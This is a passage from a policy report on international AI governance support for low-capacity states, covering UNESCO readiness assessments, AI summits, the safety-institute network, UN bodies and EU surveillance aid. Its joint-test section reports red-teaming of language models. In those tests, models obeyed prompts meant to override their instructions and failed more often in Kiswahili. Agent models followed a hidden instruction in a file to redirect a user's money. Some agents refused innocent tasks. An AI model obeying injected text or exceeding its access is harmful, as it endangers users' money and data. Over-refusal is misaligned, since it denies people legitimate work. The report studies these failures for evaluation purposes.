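Other passages of the Recommendation would help the ministry more. Under them, a government should assess whether AI is appropriate at all before adopting a system, and should prohibit any use that would break its human rights obligations. Developers and users should test risky systems broadly, in real conditions if necessary, before the systems go on the market. A state that buys AI for its police, hospitals or welfare offices should have an authority, such as a data protection regulator, that monitors the effects.

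These passages are written for states that already have a regulator with spare capacity. UNESCO knew that many members did not have one, and promised in the same text to develop a way to measure each country's readiness.

### A questionnaire for a whole country

The result was UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023), which it launched in Prague in December 2022 with advice from more than 20 experts. The questions fall into five groups, which UNESCO calls dimensions:

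- **Legal and regulatory:** whether the country has an AI strategy, a data protection law, rules for buying AI, and a way for people to get redress.
- **Social and cultural:** who uses the internet, how far people trust technology, and whether enough text exists online to train AI in the country's languages.
- **Scientific and educational:** research spending, AI degrees and public courses.
- **Economic:** jobs that need AI skills, investment and exports.
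- **Technological and infrastructural:** electricity, connection speeds, data centres and official statistics.

Some of the indicators fit poor countries badly. One is the number of Kaggle grandmasters (top competitors on a data-science contest website) per head, and many countries will have none. Much of the questionnaire measures whether a country could build AI, but a ministry that imports AI systems needs to know whether it can check them.

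The legal questions are better. After almost every question about whether a law exists, UNESCO asks whether anyone has assessed how well it works. For a national AI strategy, it also asks about a budget and a body to carry it out. UNESCO is directly trying to detect laws and strategies that exist but have little effect. But in many poor states nobody will have assessed the law, so the consultant still won't know whether it works.

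The questions have two surprising gaps. None mentions police, surveillance or face recognition, although mass surveillance is one of the two uses that the Recommendation rules out. The closest is a question about whether the government tells people when AI profiles them in public services. UNESCO also does not ask whether a government has ever refused an AI system or switched one off, although it offers the Recommendation as a basis to "accept or reject AI technologies". INTERPOL's readiness questionnaire does not ask this either.

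### Who does the work and who pays

UNESCO first looks for senior politicians who will back the assessment, because it will require data from other ministries. UNESCO then sets up a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. A consultant or research organisation coordinates the work, and when money is short one person may cover several countries. The team holds a launch event and gets training, may meet again midway, and presents a draft at a final workshop.

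The assessment gives the country a report on its strengths and gaps and a roadmap of institutions to build or improve. UNESCO publishes the report and uses it to plan further help. The method provides no funding for the roadmap, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. A country can ask for a second assessment to measure its progress, but UNESCO doesn't schedule one, whereas ICAO returns to states whether or not they want it to.

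UNESCO adjusts each assessment's scope to its budget, and the funders and the organizations that do the work vary by country. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, supported India's assessment, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI* names a law firm, Ikigai Law, as UNESCO's partner in India and reports that more than 600 people took part in consultations. In Ukraine the partner is a consultancy, according to PMCG's *AI Readiness Assessment in Ukraine*.

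The readiness assessments have no fixed duration. Chile's took just under a year, with a Chilean consulting firm under contract to UNESCO, according to indicelatam.cl, the website of the Latin American AI Index. Angola's took six months.

### How many countries have finished

When the readiness assessment method came out, IT Edge News' *UNESCO to support more than 50 countries in designing ethical AI policy* reported UNESCO's plan to support that many countries. By the time Chile had become the first country to publish its report, indicelatam.cl counted about 50 countries working with the method, 14 of them in Latin America. Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were expected to publish next. But "working with" the method can mean anything from holding a launch event to having a nearly finished report.

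Since then at least Bangladesh, El Salvador, India and Angola have completed their assessments, while Kazakhstan began only in May 2026. A reliable total for late 2026 is hard to find. Even if all 50 countries finished, the programme would cover about a quarter of UNESCO's members.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) runs a similar programme. UNDP's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) reports that the agency completed 26 national AI assessments between 2024 and July 2026 and had ten more under way. A ministry with four technicians could therefore receive two long UN questionnaires on much the same subject. The UNDP study examines what readiness means once a country is already adopting AI. This is probably the right question, because vendors sell AI systems to countries that don't yet have a roadmap.

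### From report to outcome

**Angola** presented its report on 30 June 2026. AllAfrica's *Angola Is More Than 80% Prepared for Ethical Use of AI* (2026), a story from the state news agency, took its headline from the results. The consultant found the country prepared on 50.9 percent of the indicators, partly prepared on 32.7 percent and unprepared on about 16 percent. The agency got "more than 80%" by adding the first two figures together:

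50.9 + 32.7 = 83.6

If a partly prepared indicator counted for half, the result would be about 67 percent. Giving partial answers no credit, as ICAO's auditors do, would make it 51 percent. None of these percentages measures how ready a country is, because a fast internet connection can count as much as a court's power to demand information about an AI system. UNESCO does not intend its method to rank countries, but a single large percentage makes ranking them tempting.

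According to the report, Angola lacks skilled people, coordination between ministries and a national document to guide its AI policy. UNESCO's national consultant, Vicente Lopes, contrasted these gaps with the country's investment in data centres and its network of about 28,000 kilometres of optical fibre.

Angola was already preparing an AI law when the report came out, so the report did not start that work, though it might improve the draft. The ministry responsible for telecommunications started the assessment, and experts linked to that ministry carried it out with UNESCO's support, although UNESCO's method calls for an independent consultant. Five months after the report came out, there seems to be no public sign that Angola has passed the law, staffed a new office, or tested or stopped any system. That is too short a time to call the assessment a failure.

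Bangladesh has had longer to act on its assessment, UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report*, which came out on 23 November 2025. A year later, it is still hard to find a law, a staffed office or a test of an AI system that anyone has traced to the report. Officials may be using it in ways outsiders haven't noticed, and parliaments rarely pass a technology law within a year. But UNESCO and UNDP could easily ask the ministry which recommendations it has carried out and publish the answer.

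**El Salvador** had already done much of what a readiness assessment would recommend before it received one. UNESCO prepared the report with the country's existing National Artificial Intelligence Agency. Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes strong legal structures, including data protection and cybersecurity laws, that make the country a regional leader on readiness indicators.

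El Salvador shows how a list of laws can mislead. Under a state of emergency that began in March 2022, Salvadoran police have arrested more than 80,000 people, many without a warrant. When parliament passed the data protection and cybersecurity laws in 2024, press freedom groups feared that officials would use the right to delete personal data to make news sites remove stories. UNESCO's questionnaire counts a right of deletion as a feature of a good data protection law, which it usually is. Whether it protects people in El Salvador depends on who applies it, which the questionnaire barely covers.

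Chile, which has far more capacity than these three, went further. In May 2024 the government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. Chile had adopted its first AI policy in 2021, before the assessment method existed, so it is hard to tell how much the assessment added. It may have helped Chile's more capable ministry decide what to do next, while the Angolan ministry learned mostly that it lacks the staff it needs.

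There seems to be no public record in any of the four countries of the government testing or rejecting an AI system because of its readiness assessment. This fits Finnemore's finding that UNESCO can teach governments to create offices. The first question on UNESCO's list is whether a government plans to set up a national AI ethics commission.

### What a police chief or a welfare office gets from it

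If the camera vendor approaches the interior ministry in the month that UNESCO's assessment starts, the cameras will be installed and the free year at least half over by the time the final report recommends rules for buying AI. Those rules might not apply anyway, because a free trial may not legally count as a purchase. The police chief would have learned more from a day with INTERPOL's toolkit, which explains what a match threshold does, and a hospital physicist would learn more from the IAEA's webinars on AI and radiation.

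UNESCO does have a tool for judging a single system, the *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023). A project team uses it to describe what it wants to do, ask whether AI is a proportionate way to do it, and name who is responsible. The team then works through safety, fairness, privacy, human oversight and other principles. This is close to what the ministry needs before it signs anything. But UNESCO's plan for each country introduces the tool at the final workshop, when the national team discusses whether to adopt it.

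The opposite order might work better in a state with few staff. Filling in one form about one real set of cameras would quickly show that nobody can measure false matches and that no law covers face recognition. The ministry would then know which gaps to fix first, and UNESCO could study the rest of the country afterwards. But one form would not cover systems in other ministries.

Those other ministries are the best argument for a general forum. A welfare ministry may buy software that decides which families to investigate for fraud, a school system may use AI to mark exams, and a court may use it to draft judgments. These uses fall outside the remits of ICAO, the IAEA and INTERPOL, and the ITU addresses them mainly through general courses for officials. UNESCO's Recommendation covers all of them, and it names welfare, employment and the courts among the sensitive areas where states should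 monitor the AI they buy.

A national assessment can also lead to a rule that covers several sectors, which no sector body could make. UNESCO asks whether a country has a special approval process for buying AI. If Angola introduced one, it would cover police cameras, radiotherapy software and the welfare ministry's fraud detector, and a few specialists in one office could serve all three buyers. UNESCO's joint training programme with the ITU could teach officials to run the process. The process would still be useful only if someone in that office could interpret a test result.

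The Recommendation and the readiness assessments barely cover frontier AI. In the Recommendation, UNESCO calls for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", but the readiness questions contain nothing about general-purpose models. The risks of those models do reach poorer states, including through language. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a November 2026 summary of work by the UN's scientific panel on AI, reports that people can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. It suggests that countries test systems in their own languages with native speakers. UNESCO already asks whether data exist to train AI in a country's languages, and could easily add a question about whether anyone has tested AI in those languages.

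### What evaluators have examined

No published evaluation seems to have examined whether the readiness assessments change what governments do, though the UN's Joint Inspection Unit (2026) has reviewed UNESCO as a whole. It credits UNESCO with stronger audit and evaluation functions, but found that UNESCO does not yet use evaluation findings systematically in its planning and applies internal controls inconsistently, particularly in field operations. It also reported staffing gaps and limits in how UNESCO monitors performance.

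These findings, which do not concern AI specifically, are relevant to the readiness programme because UNESCO's field offices deliver it and because its success depends on someone checking what happens after the report. An understaffed field office will probably prioritise the next country's launch event over last year's roadmap.

### The forum in Riyadh

The best evidence that a repressive government has used UNESCO's work to make its AI policy look ethical is a conference rather than a readiness assessment. UNESCO has held a Global Forum on the Ethics of AI since 2022, and held the fourth in Riyadh in September 2026. The Saudi Data and AI Authority and a Saudi centre for AI research and ethics co-hosted it, according to DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Saudi Arabia imprisons people for what they write online, though it is not a low-capacity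 state in AI.

Saudi officials and media openly treated the forum as a source of prestige. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *UNESCO AI Ethics Forum Highlights Saudi Arabia's Global Standing, Culture Minister Says* (2026), the minister says hosting it reflects the kingdom's advanced international position. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia to Host Fourth UNESCO Global Forum* presents it as a sign of "growing international confidence" in the country. UNESCO added to the prestige a week before the forum, when its Director-General, Khaled El-Anany, welcomed the kingdom's efforts on ethical AI, according to Ajel News' *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* (2026).

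At the forum's opening in Riyadh, the head of the Saudi authority said that countries should govern AI by common principles while tailoring policies to national priorities and cultural contexts (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). The Recommendation also allows for local customs, but with regard to "the precedence and universality of human rights", a condition that does not appear in Xinhua's account of his speech.

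UNESCO did not approve any Saudi AI system, and there is a case for holding the forum where the host might hear criticism. Critics did object when Riyadh hosted a different UN event, the Internet Governance Forum, in December 2024. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia calls for humanitarian AI after tightening screws on rights protesters* reports the incredulity of activists campaigning for people serving decades in prison over social media posts. The UNESCO forum seems to have drawn less public criticism, perhaps because it is less well known.

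Kazakhstan will be a harder test of the readiness assessment, which UNESCO's Almaty office launched there in May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO's AI Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2026). INTERPOL and UNICRI are advising the country's police on AI at the same time, but UNESCO's consultants could complete the report without mentioning the police if they keep to the standard questions. UNESCO encourages them to add their own questions.

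## AI summits, safety institutes and the UN dialogue

UNESCO's readiness questions do not cover general-purpose models, and the sector bodies barely deal with them. Three newer forums address these models: a series of summits, a network of government testing institutes, and a United Nations process with its own scientific panel. The evidence on these forums concerns AI directly, but most of it is about who attended and what they signed, and only the institutes have published test results.

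### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India have hosted the others. According to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, the Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South.

A few poorer states have attended the AI summits from the start. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of serious harm from frontier models. Rwanda was the only low-income signatory, and five more were lower-middle-income: India, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Ukraine. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) lists only ten countries and the EU as signatories of the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, and all ten countries are rich. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed a separate ministerial statement in Seoul.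 About 60 countries signed the Paris statement of 2025, but Britain and the United States refused, and it dealt much less with catastrophic risks than the Bletchley Declaration had.

For a low-capacity state, the most useful product of the summits is probably the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI that began at the Bletchley summit. Contributors from 33 countries worked on the January 2025 edition, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). In September 2026, policymakers and academics met at Kenya's Daystar University to hear the findings of the 2026 edition (Kimaiyo, 2026, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities*). An interior ministry with four technicians could not produce such a survey but can read it for free, although the ministry won't learn from it which product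 to buy.

The summits offer such a ministry little else. Nobody checks whether governments keep the promises they make there, and a government that breaks them loses at most some credibility.

### One African member

The institutes' network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya was the only African founding member, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

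The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that in late 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. They dropped "safety" from the name and decided to concentrate on the science of testing. The same ten members, none of which is a low-income country, met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

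Kenya is only partly a low-capacity state, and Chad or Malawi would start with much less capacity. Kenya has a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, universities with AI researchers and a special envoy for technology. But it has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, and most of the money for its AI research comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, according to the International Science Council (2026).

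The network has given Kenya a part in joint tests, shared documents and a place at meetings. It does not seem to have announced funding for poorer members or staff exchanges, such as placing a Kenyan tester in London or Singapore for a year.

### The joint tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of the network's three joint tests to establish which institute did what. The table follows that account.

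| Test | Models | Method | Who ran the models | Kenya's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | None recorded |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages, and a cybersecurity strand | Singapore and the United Kingdom, with extra runs by Japan and Australia | Checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers |
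| July 2025 | Two unnamed models acting as agents | Fraud and data-leak tasks in nine languages, and a cybersecurity strand | Singapore and the United Kingdom, with extra runs by Australia, France, South Korea and the EU | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and checked the Kiswahili ones, helped analyse the cybersecurity results |

The institutes' multilingual test of February 2025 started from about 700 English prompts. Some asked for help with violent crime, tax evasion or plagiarism, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, though a few languages got only part of the set. Singapore put the prompts to both models, and a third model judged each answer acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help someone do harm. People who knew the language then judged the answers too, and their judgments took precedence.

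Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that, on average, 85.1 percent of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages stayed within about 10 to 15 points of English. In Kiswahili, the two models were up to 31 points apart in some categories, and at least one resisted only about half of the attempts to trick it. Sometimes a model warned in Kiswahili that a request was harmful but still gave part of the instructions.

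Translation alone did not make the test fair. One prompt asked for help breaching the copyright of a T. S. Eliot poem. The Canadian annotators, who judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless.

The July 2025 test was harder because the models could act. In one type of task, an agent had to read a file in which an attacker had hidden an order to send the user's money elsewhere. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46 percent for the larger model and 23 percent for the smaller one. An agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or, in some tasks, by being unable to work its tools, so not every failure was harmful. Each language had only 156 tasks and one run, so a two-point gap between languages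 is about three tasks and could be chance. The gap between the two models is much too large to dismiss as chance.

The test also showed that AI judges are a poor substitute for people. In the earlier test, the judge disagreed with the Kenyan annotators on no more than 5 percent of Kiswahili answers. In the agent test, the two judges disagreed with people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and the results were generally worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually too lenient. In one case they judged an order to move money out of stolen accounts harmless. Regulators with few staff would most want to automate this work, but they are likely to need the languages in which the AI judges did worst.

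The named models date from 2024, so these percentages are a poor guide to the models a ministry would buy today. The finding about judges deserves more weight because it concerns a method that testers still use.

### What a small member could take home

Both reports list the same four Kenyans as contributors, so a team no bigger than the interior ministry's technical staff could take part. The four gained practice and credit as authors, and they influenced the content of one test by contributing ten tasks on phishing and impersonation that covered frauds that matter in Kenya. The prompts from the February test are also public, as is Moonshot, the open-source program Singapore used to run it.

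Adan and colleagues are less impressed. Four institutes helped design the July test without leading it, and of these only Kenya's has no record of running a model. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the leading institutes decided how to score them. Adan and colleagues call this a control gap, meaning that a country can supply tasks and language skills but still be unable to repeat the test when a company updates its model.

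They acknowledge that their evidence has limits. It consists of documents, which can't show whether Kenya wanted to run models. Canada has no record of running any either, so national income does not fully explain the pattern. They also found no documented right for Kenya to reuse the tests, but this matters less for the prompts that anyone can download.

Equipment may not be the main obstacle to AI safety testing in low-capacity states. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that took about two hours on one consumer computer. The researchers put 75 harmful requests to a small open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It gave no unsafe answers in English, but 35 of its 375 answers (9.3 percent) were unsafe across five other languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Hindi. Eight of the 35 were in Swahili.

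A ministry could copy this method if a Swahili speaker judged which answers were unsafe. The researchers used machine translation and left that judgment to another small model, and the network's July results are a reason to distrust that step in Swahili. Reading 100 answers at three minutes each would take five hours. The ministry would also need someone with the authority to set aside that time and act on the result, which is harder to obtain than the software.

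The network's newest advice suits such a test. At Seoul, its members completed their first guide to good practice, written for outside evaluators. France's institute also published advice for evaluators with few resources. According to UK AISI's summary, they should first identify the decision the test will inform and the results that would change it, then start small. Before testing a Swahili police assistant, the ministry could write down how many unsafe answers would make it cancel the purchase.

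None of this would show whether a model can help make a pathogen. Testing for that takes specialist knowledge and often more access than an ordinary customer has. Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects, and none documented access to a model before its release, so the projects' results came after the company had decided to sell it.

### The panel and the dialogue

The UN's two new bodies have a much wider membership. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

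Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. About 75 of the UN's 193 members are low-income or lower-middle-income countries. Even if all 30 absent members were in that group, about 45 of its countries took part, far more than at Bletchley. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, a state of about 50,000 people, will chair the next one, in New York in May 2027.

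The seat gives these governments some influence over the agenda. Before the meeting, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Capacity-building and safety overlap for a ministry that can't test what it buys. But a government that asks for capacity may also mean data centres and software companies. The co-chairs' summary of the meeting, as reported in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, mentions computing power, data and connectivity as well as institutions.

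The panel's preliminary report covers frontier AI, finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. It also warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. The co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought that would politicise the science. This may protect the panel's standing, but governments that lack advisers must work out the policy consequences on their own.

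The first UN Global Dialogue, held in Geneva, produced a summary of common ground among delegates but no commitments. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for implementation "backed by financing & measurable progress" in its statement to the meeting, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, still see the dialogue as a rare opportunity, since other routes to international cooperation are closing. The dialogue may not last, because the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session.

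### Three billion dollars, on paper

UN members asked for "innovative voluntary financing options" in the Global Digital Compact, their 2024 agreement on technology (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). Secretary-General António Guterres responded with a report in 2025. Its options included donations from cryptocurrency exchanges, bonds that raise money now against later pledges, and debt relief for countries that spend the savings on AI skills, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The report also proposed paying grants only when a project reaches agreed results, which few of the programmes in the other sectors do.

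In his speech at the Delhi summit, Guterres set a target of $3 billion for a Global Fund on AI, which he said was less than one percent of a single technology company's yearly revenue. Divided equally among 130 developing countries over ten years, it would come to about $2.3 million per country a year. That is roughly six times what the IAEA spent per country on its national projects in 2012, and it could support a small testing office. Guterres listed the fund's purposes as skills, data, computing power and "inclusive ecosystems", so a testing office would have to qualify under skills. There seems to be no public record of any government or company paying into the fund.

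A network for AI training, the AI Capacity Development Network, began in Geneva on 5 July 2026 with UN support. A centre at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology (JKUAT) in Kenya is a founding member. The network is too new to have results.

Kenya is also the African member of the safety institutes' network, and France invited it to the G7 discussions in June 2026. It earned these places by having a strategy and an envoy ready. But organisers who want an African partner can invite Kenya again and consider that enough, while most of the more than 50 other African states get only what is open to everyone.

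### China's rival offer

China has made capacity-building central to its AI diplomacy. It proposed the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on the subject, and that September it published a plan promising training and seminars for developing countries. In July 2026 it offered 5,000 specialised training places, according to *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), an article from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. That is nearly 40 per developing country, enough to matter in a small ministry if the courses cover testing, but it is unclear from the offer whether they do.

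On 16 July, 29 countries, including Laos, Pakistan, Indonesia and Russia, signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization there (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Ten of them were African (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). Seven more states, including Togo, Tanzania and Sudan, signed two weeks later (Fudan University, 2026). The organisation attracted more poor states in one month than the institutes' network has in two years.

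Experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues described the new organisation as mostly optics, without clear commitments and with few African participants. The criticism about optics is fair so far, since members have a treaty and a headquarters city but no published programme of work. The claim of few African participants is hard to square with the fact that ten of the 29 signatories are African. The experts spoke anonymously, and the meeting was largely Western.

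They also suggested that China has helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A ministry can run such a model on its own computers without paying for each use, and no foreign government can cut off its access, but someone has to test the model.

The United States offers Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Its public documents so far include no roadmap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the Shanghai agreement in July, so poorer states need not choose between the two.

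### From test reports to standards

Few officials in a small ministry will read a test report of more than a hundred pages. A technical standard could state the report's main lesson in a sentence that they can copy into a contract. Fort argues that safety institutes should help write such standards, because the institutes have technical staff and government authority and already work with each other.

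Fort compares three groups that could do the writing. The rich countries that signed the Seoul Declaration could work fast and know the subject, but other states would have little reason to accept the result as theirs. A group that added China would have more legitimacy and might agree on basics such as how to respond to an accident. The third is the AI committee shared by two private standards bodies, ISO and IEC, whose members include Brazil, Egypt and India. Fort rates it high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise.

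Low-capacity states would gain most from the third group but would also wait longest for its work. ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years and charge for most of their texts. The institutes don't depend on such sales, so they could publish free versions. The ITU has the widest membership, but Fort doubts that it is careful enough, and the leaked face-recognition draft gives that view some support.

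The joint tests provide material for a standard that could require any company using an AI judge to compare its judgments with those of native speakers in each language the product supports, and to publish how often they disagree. A ministry could then ask a vendor for a single figure, the disagreement rate. The network's July 2026 guide would be a good starting point, although the topics UK AISI highlights from it, such as choosing benchmarks and keeping logs, do not include language.

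Testing standards can also create false confidence. Scholefield and colleagues cite UK AISI's view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can list every way the model might cause harm. If vendors could advertise a system as "tested to an international standard", many buyers would take that as a guarantee of safety.

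### Who can make a frontier model safe?

A more basic objection to involving poor states in frontier AI safety is that testing a model doesn't change it. The developer chooses the training data, teaches the model what to refuse and protects it from theft. If the model can help someone make a weapon, a buyer in a country with no AI industry can find this out but can't fix it.

Most proposals for international agreements place responsibility on the developers of large AI models. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computing. The suggested thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models above the threshold would have to submit to tests, security checks or audits. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of safety institutes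 could order a developer to pause.

These duties would fall on very few countries. According to the UN panel, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. A state with no such computing power would have nothing to enforce, as under the aviation-style certification scheme, but it would benefit if others complied. It could vote for such a treaty, and the UN dialogue is the only forum discussed here where its vote would count as much as that of the United States.

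Some dangers also arise before a model has a buyer, so no country's purchasing rules would prevent them. One expert whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed to a recent breach of data and credentials at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which happened while OpenAI researchers were testing unreleased models.

However, the objection is too strong for harms that depend on how people use a model. In the agent test, one model passed twice as often as the other, so a buyer unable to improve either could still have chosen the better one. A buyer also decides what an agent can access. If a welfare office gives its assistant no access to payments, a hidden instruction in a file can't make the assistant send anyone money, however vulnerable the model is to such instructions.

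Buyers can also demand evidence that a model is safe. Some writers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would require developers to prove a model safe before it goes further, rather than leaving governments to prove it dangerous. A ministry can apply the same rule in a tender without waiting for a treaty, for example by refusing to buy if the vendor has no test results in Kiswahili. One small customer may not persuade a large company to run the tests, but twenty governments with the same clause in their contracts might.

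Open models leave the user with even more responsibility. Once a ministry has downloaded one, the developer can't correct or withdraw that copy, so only the ministry can switch it off if it starts giving dangerous answers. Anyone with modest skills can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

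## When assistance makes harmful systems look approved, and what limits the risk

An international body can contribute to the harm a government does in two ways. It can give the government a new capability, such as listening to phone calls, and it can make a system seem legitimate, so that judges, journalists or donors accept what they would otherwise have questioned. The UN's goTravel software gives a government a capability and perhaps some legitimacy too, whereas Azerbaijan got only a flattering headline from its interview with UNICRI.

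Capability and legitimation need different remedies. A drone flies just as well if nobody knows who paid for it, so the only protection is to withhold it or take it back. Legitimation depends on what people believe, and they may change their minds once they learn how little the body checked. Approval does no harm unless people think the body has checked far more than it has.

### Four routes to approval

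A training certificate is the simplest way for assistance to make a harmful system look approved. Suppose an international body teaches ten of the interior ministry's officers to review face matches, and the ministry puts the certificates and the body's logo in a press release. If police then arrest the wrong traveller, a spokesman can truthfully say that the UN trained the operators. But the certificates show only that ten people attended a course, and nobody has tested the cameras.

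A technical standard can specify how to build a system without addressing whether to have it. A judge with no engineer to consult might take compliance with an ITU standard on video surveillance as permission to scan every traveller, a mistake an engineer would not make.

A toolkit can make a harmful system look approved when it assumes the system will be adopted, as INTERPOL's readiness questionnaire largely does. A ministry that completes the questionnaire has a thick file of INTERPOL forms that it filled in itself, and a member of parliament who sees the file may assume that INTERPOL read it.

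Delivering equipment without monitoring how it is later used can do the most damage, because the government gets the capability as well as the appearance of approval. People reasonably assume that a donor looked into a government before giving it a wiretapping centre. Even if the donor did, the equipment often outlasts that government.

### The EU's surveillance aid to Africa

The EU Emergency Trust Fund for Africa is a well-documented example of such delivery. The EU and its member states set it up in 2015 to tackle instability and irregular migration, and it ran programmes in 26 countries. Much of the money went to jobs and humanitarian aid, but some paid for biometric databases and border surveillance. The case is not about AI, so its lessons apply only by analogy, although face-recognition systems search databases of this kind.

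In October 2021 six campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. According to Privacy International's *Complaint on EU surveillance transfers to third countries*, they objected to training in surveillance techniques as well as to equipment. One of their examples was Niger, where they said a fund project had given the authorities drones, cameras, surveillance software, a wiretapping centre and a device that identifies nearby mobile phones, during a crackdown on activists.

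In November 2022, Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, issued her *Decision on how the European Commission assessed the human rights impact*. Her staff reviewed 20 of the fund's actions and found that the risk sections of their planning documents mostly covered logistics, such as possible delays. Only three documents named a concrete risk to human rights and matched it with a measure to reduce it. In another, the only measure was "assessing human rights risks".

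The fund also approved projects quickly. The Commission advised that one session of expert review should be enough, and the committee that made the final decision could have as little as five working days to read a proposal. O'Reilly saw no evidence that anyone had consulted civil society in the countries concerned.

The Commission replied that no rule obliged it to assess the impact on human rights beforehand, that its experts reviewed each proposal, and that it could suspend funding after abuses. O'Reilly thought these measures insufficient because suspension comes after the harm and did not appear possible for projects that transferred technology or skills. The Commission had also told one of the groups that the fund had no mandate to monitor how a country used its tools once a project ended. A government could therefore use a border surveillance drone to watch its critics after the project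 without the Commission monitoring it.

O'Reilly asked whether the Commission had properly informed itself of the risks, and concluded that it could not show that it had. She said she was not deciding whether the EU should have transferred the surveillance capabilities, and she made no finding about what happened in Niger. The EU might still have sent the drones there after a thorough assessment, but the Commission would have had to write down why.

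### What the Commission changed

O'Reilly suggested that the Commission require a human rights assessment for every future trust fund project, either as a separate document or as a distinct section of the proposal. But this fund had stopped signing contracts for new operations in December 2021, eleven months before her decision. The Commission seems not to have replied publicly to her suggestion.

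Two years later, the European Court of Auditors found much the same problem in the same fund. According to its report *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024), five of the sampled planning documents covered border or security work in very unstable areas, and two of those five mentioned no risk to human rights. The auditors also read 58 reports by EU staff on project visits, only one of which recorded a check on whether the project was doing harm.

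In its formal reply, *The EU trust fund for Africa* (2024), the European Commission accepted the auditors' recommendations on human rights. By the end of 2025 it was to assess the risk in each project, write down how staff should report allegations of abuse, and record why it continued or suspended support. It also said that its existing procedures were robust, and promised more guidance and training. It did not promise the separate assessment that O'Reilly had suggested.

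The EU's diplomatic service, which runs civilian missions abroad, received a gentler ruling in 2023. In *How the European External Action Service assesses the potential human rights risk*, European Ombudsman O'Reilly accepted the service's own due diligence process in place of a separate assessment, provided it used a similar method. She suggested several changes, including reassessing human rights at every stage of an activity.

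### "They would buy it anyway"

The main defence of surveillance aid is that governments will buy such systems anyway and that engagement makes them safer. INTERPOL defends its toolkit the same way. Research on surveillance exports supports part of this argument.

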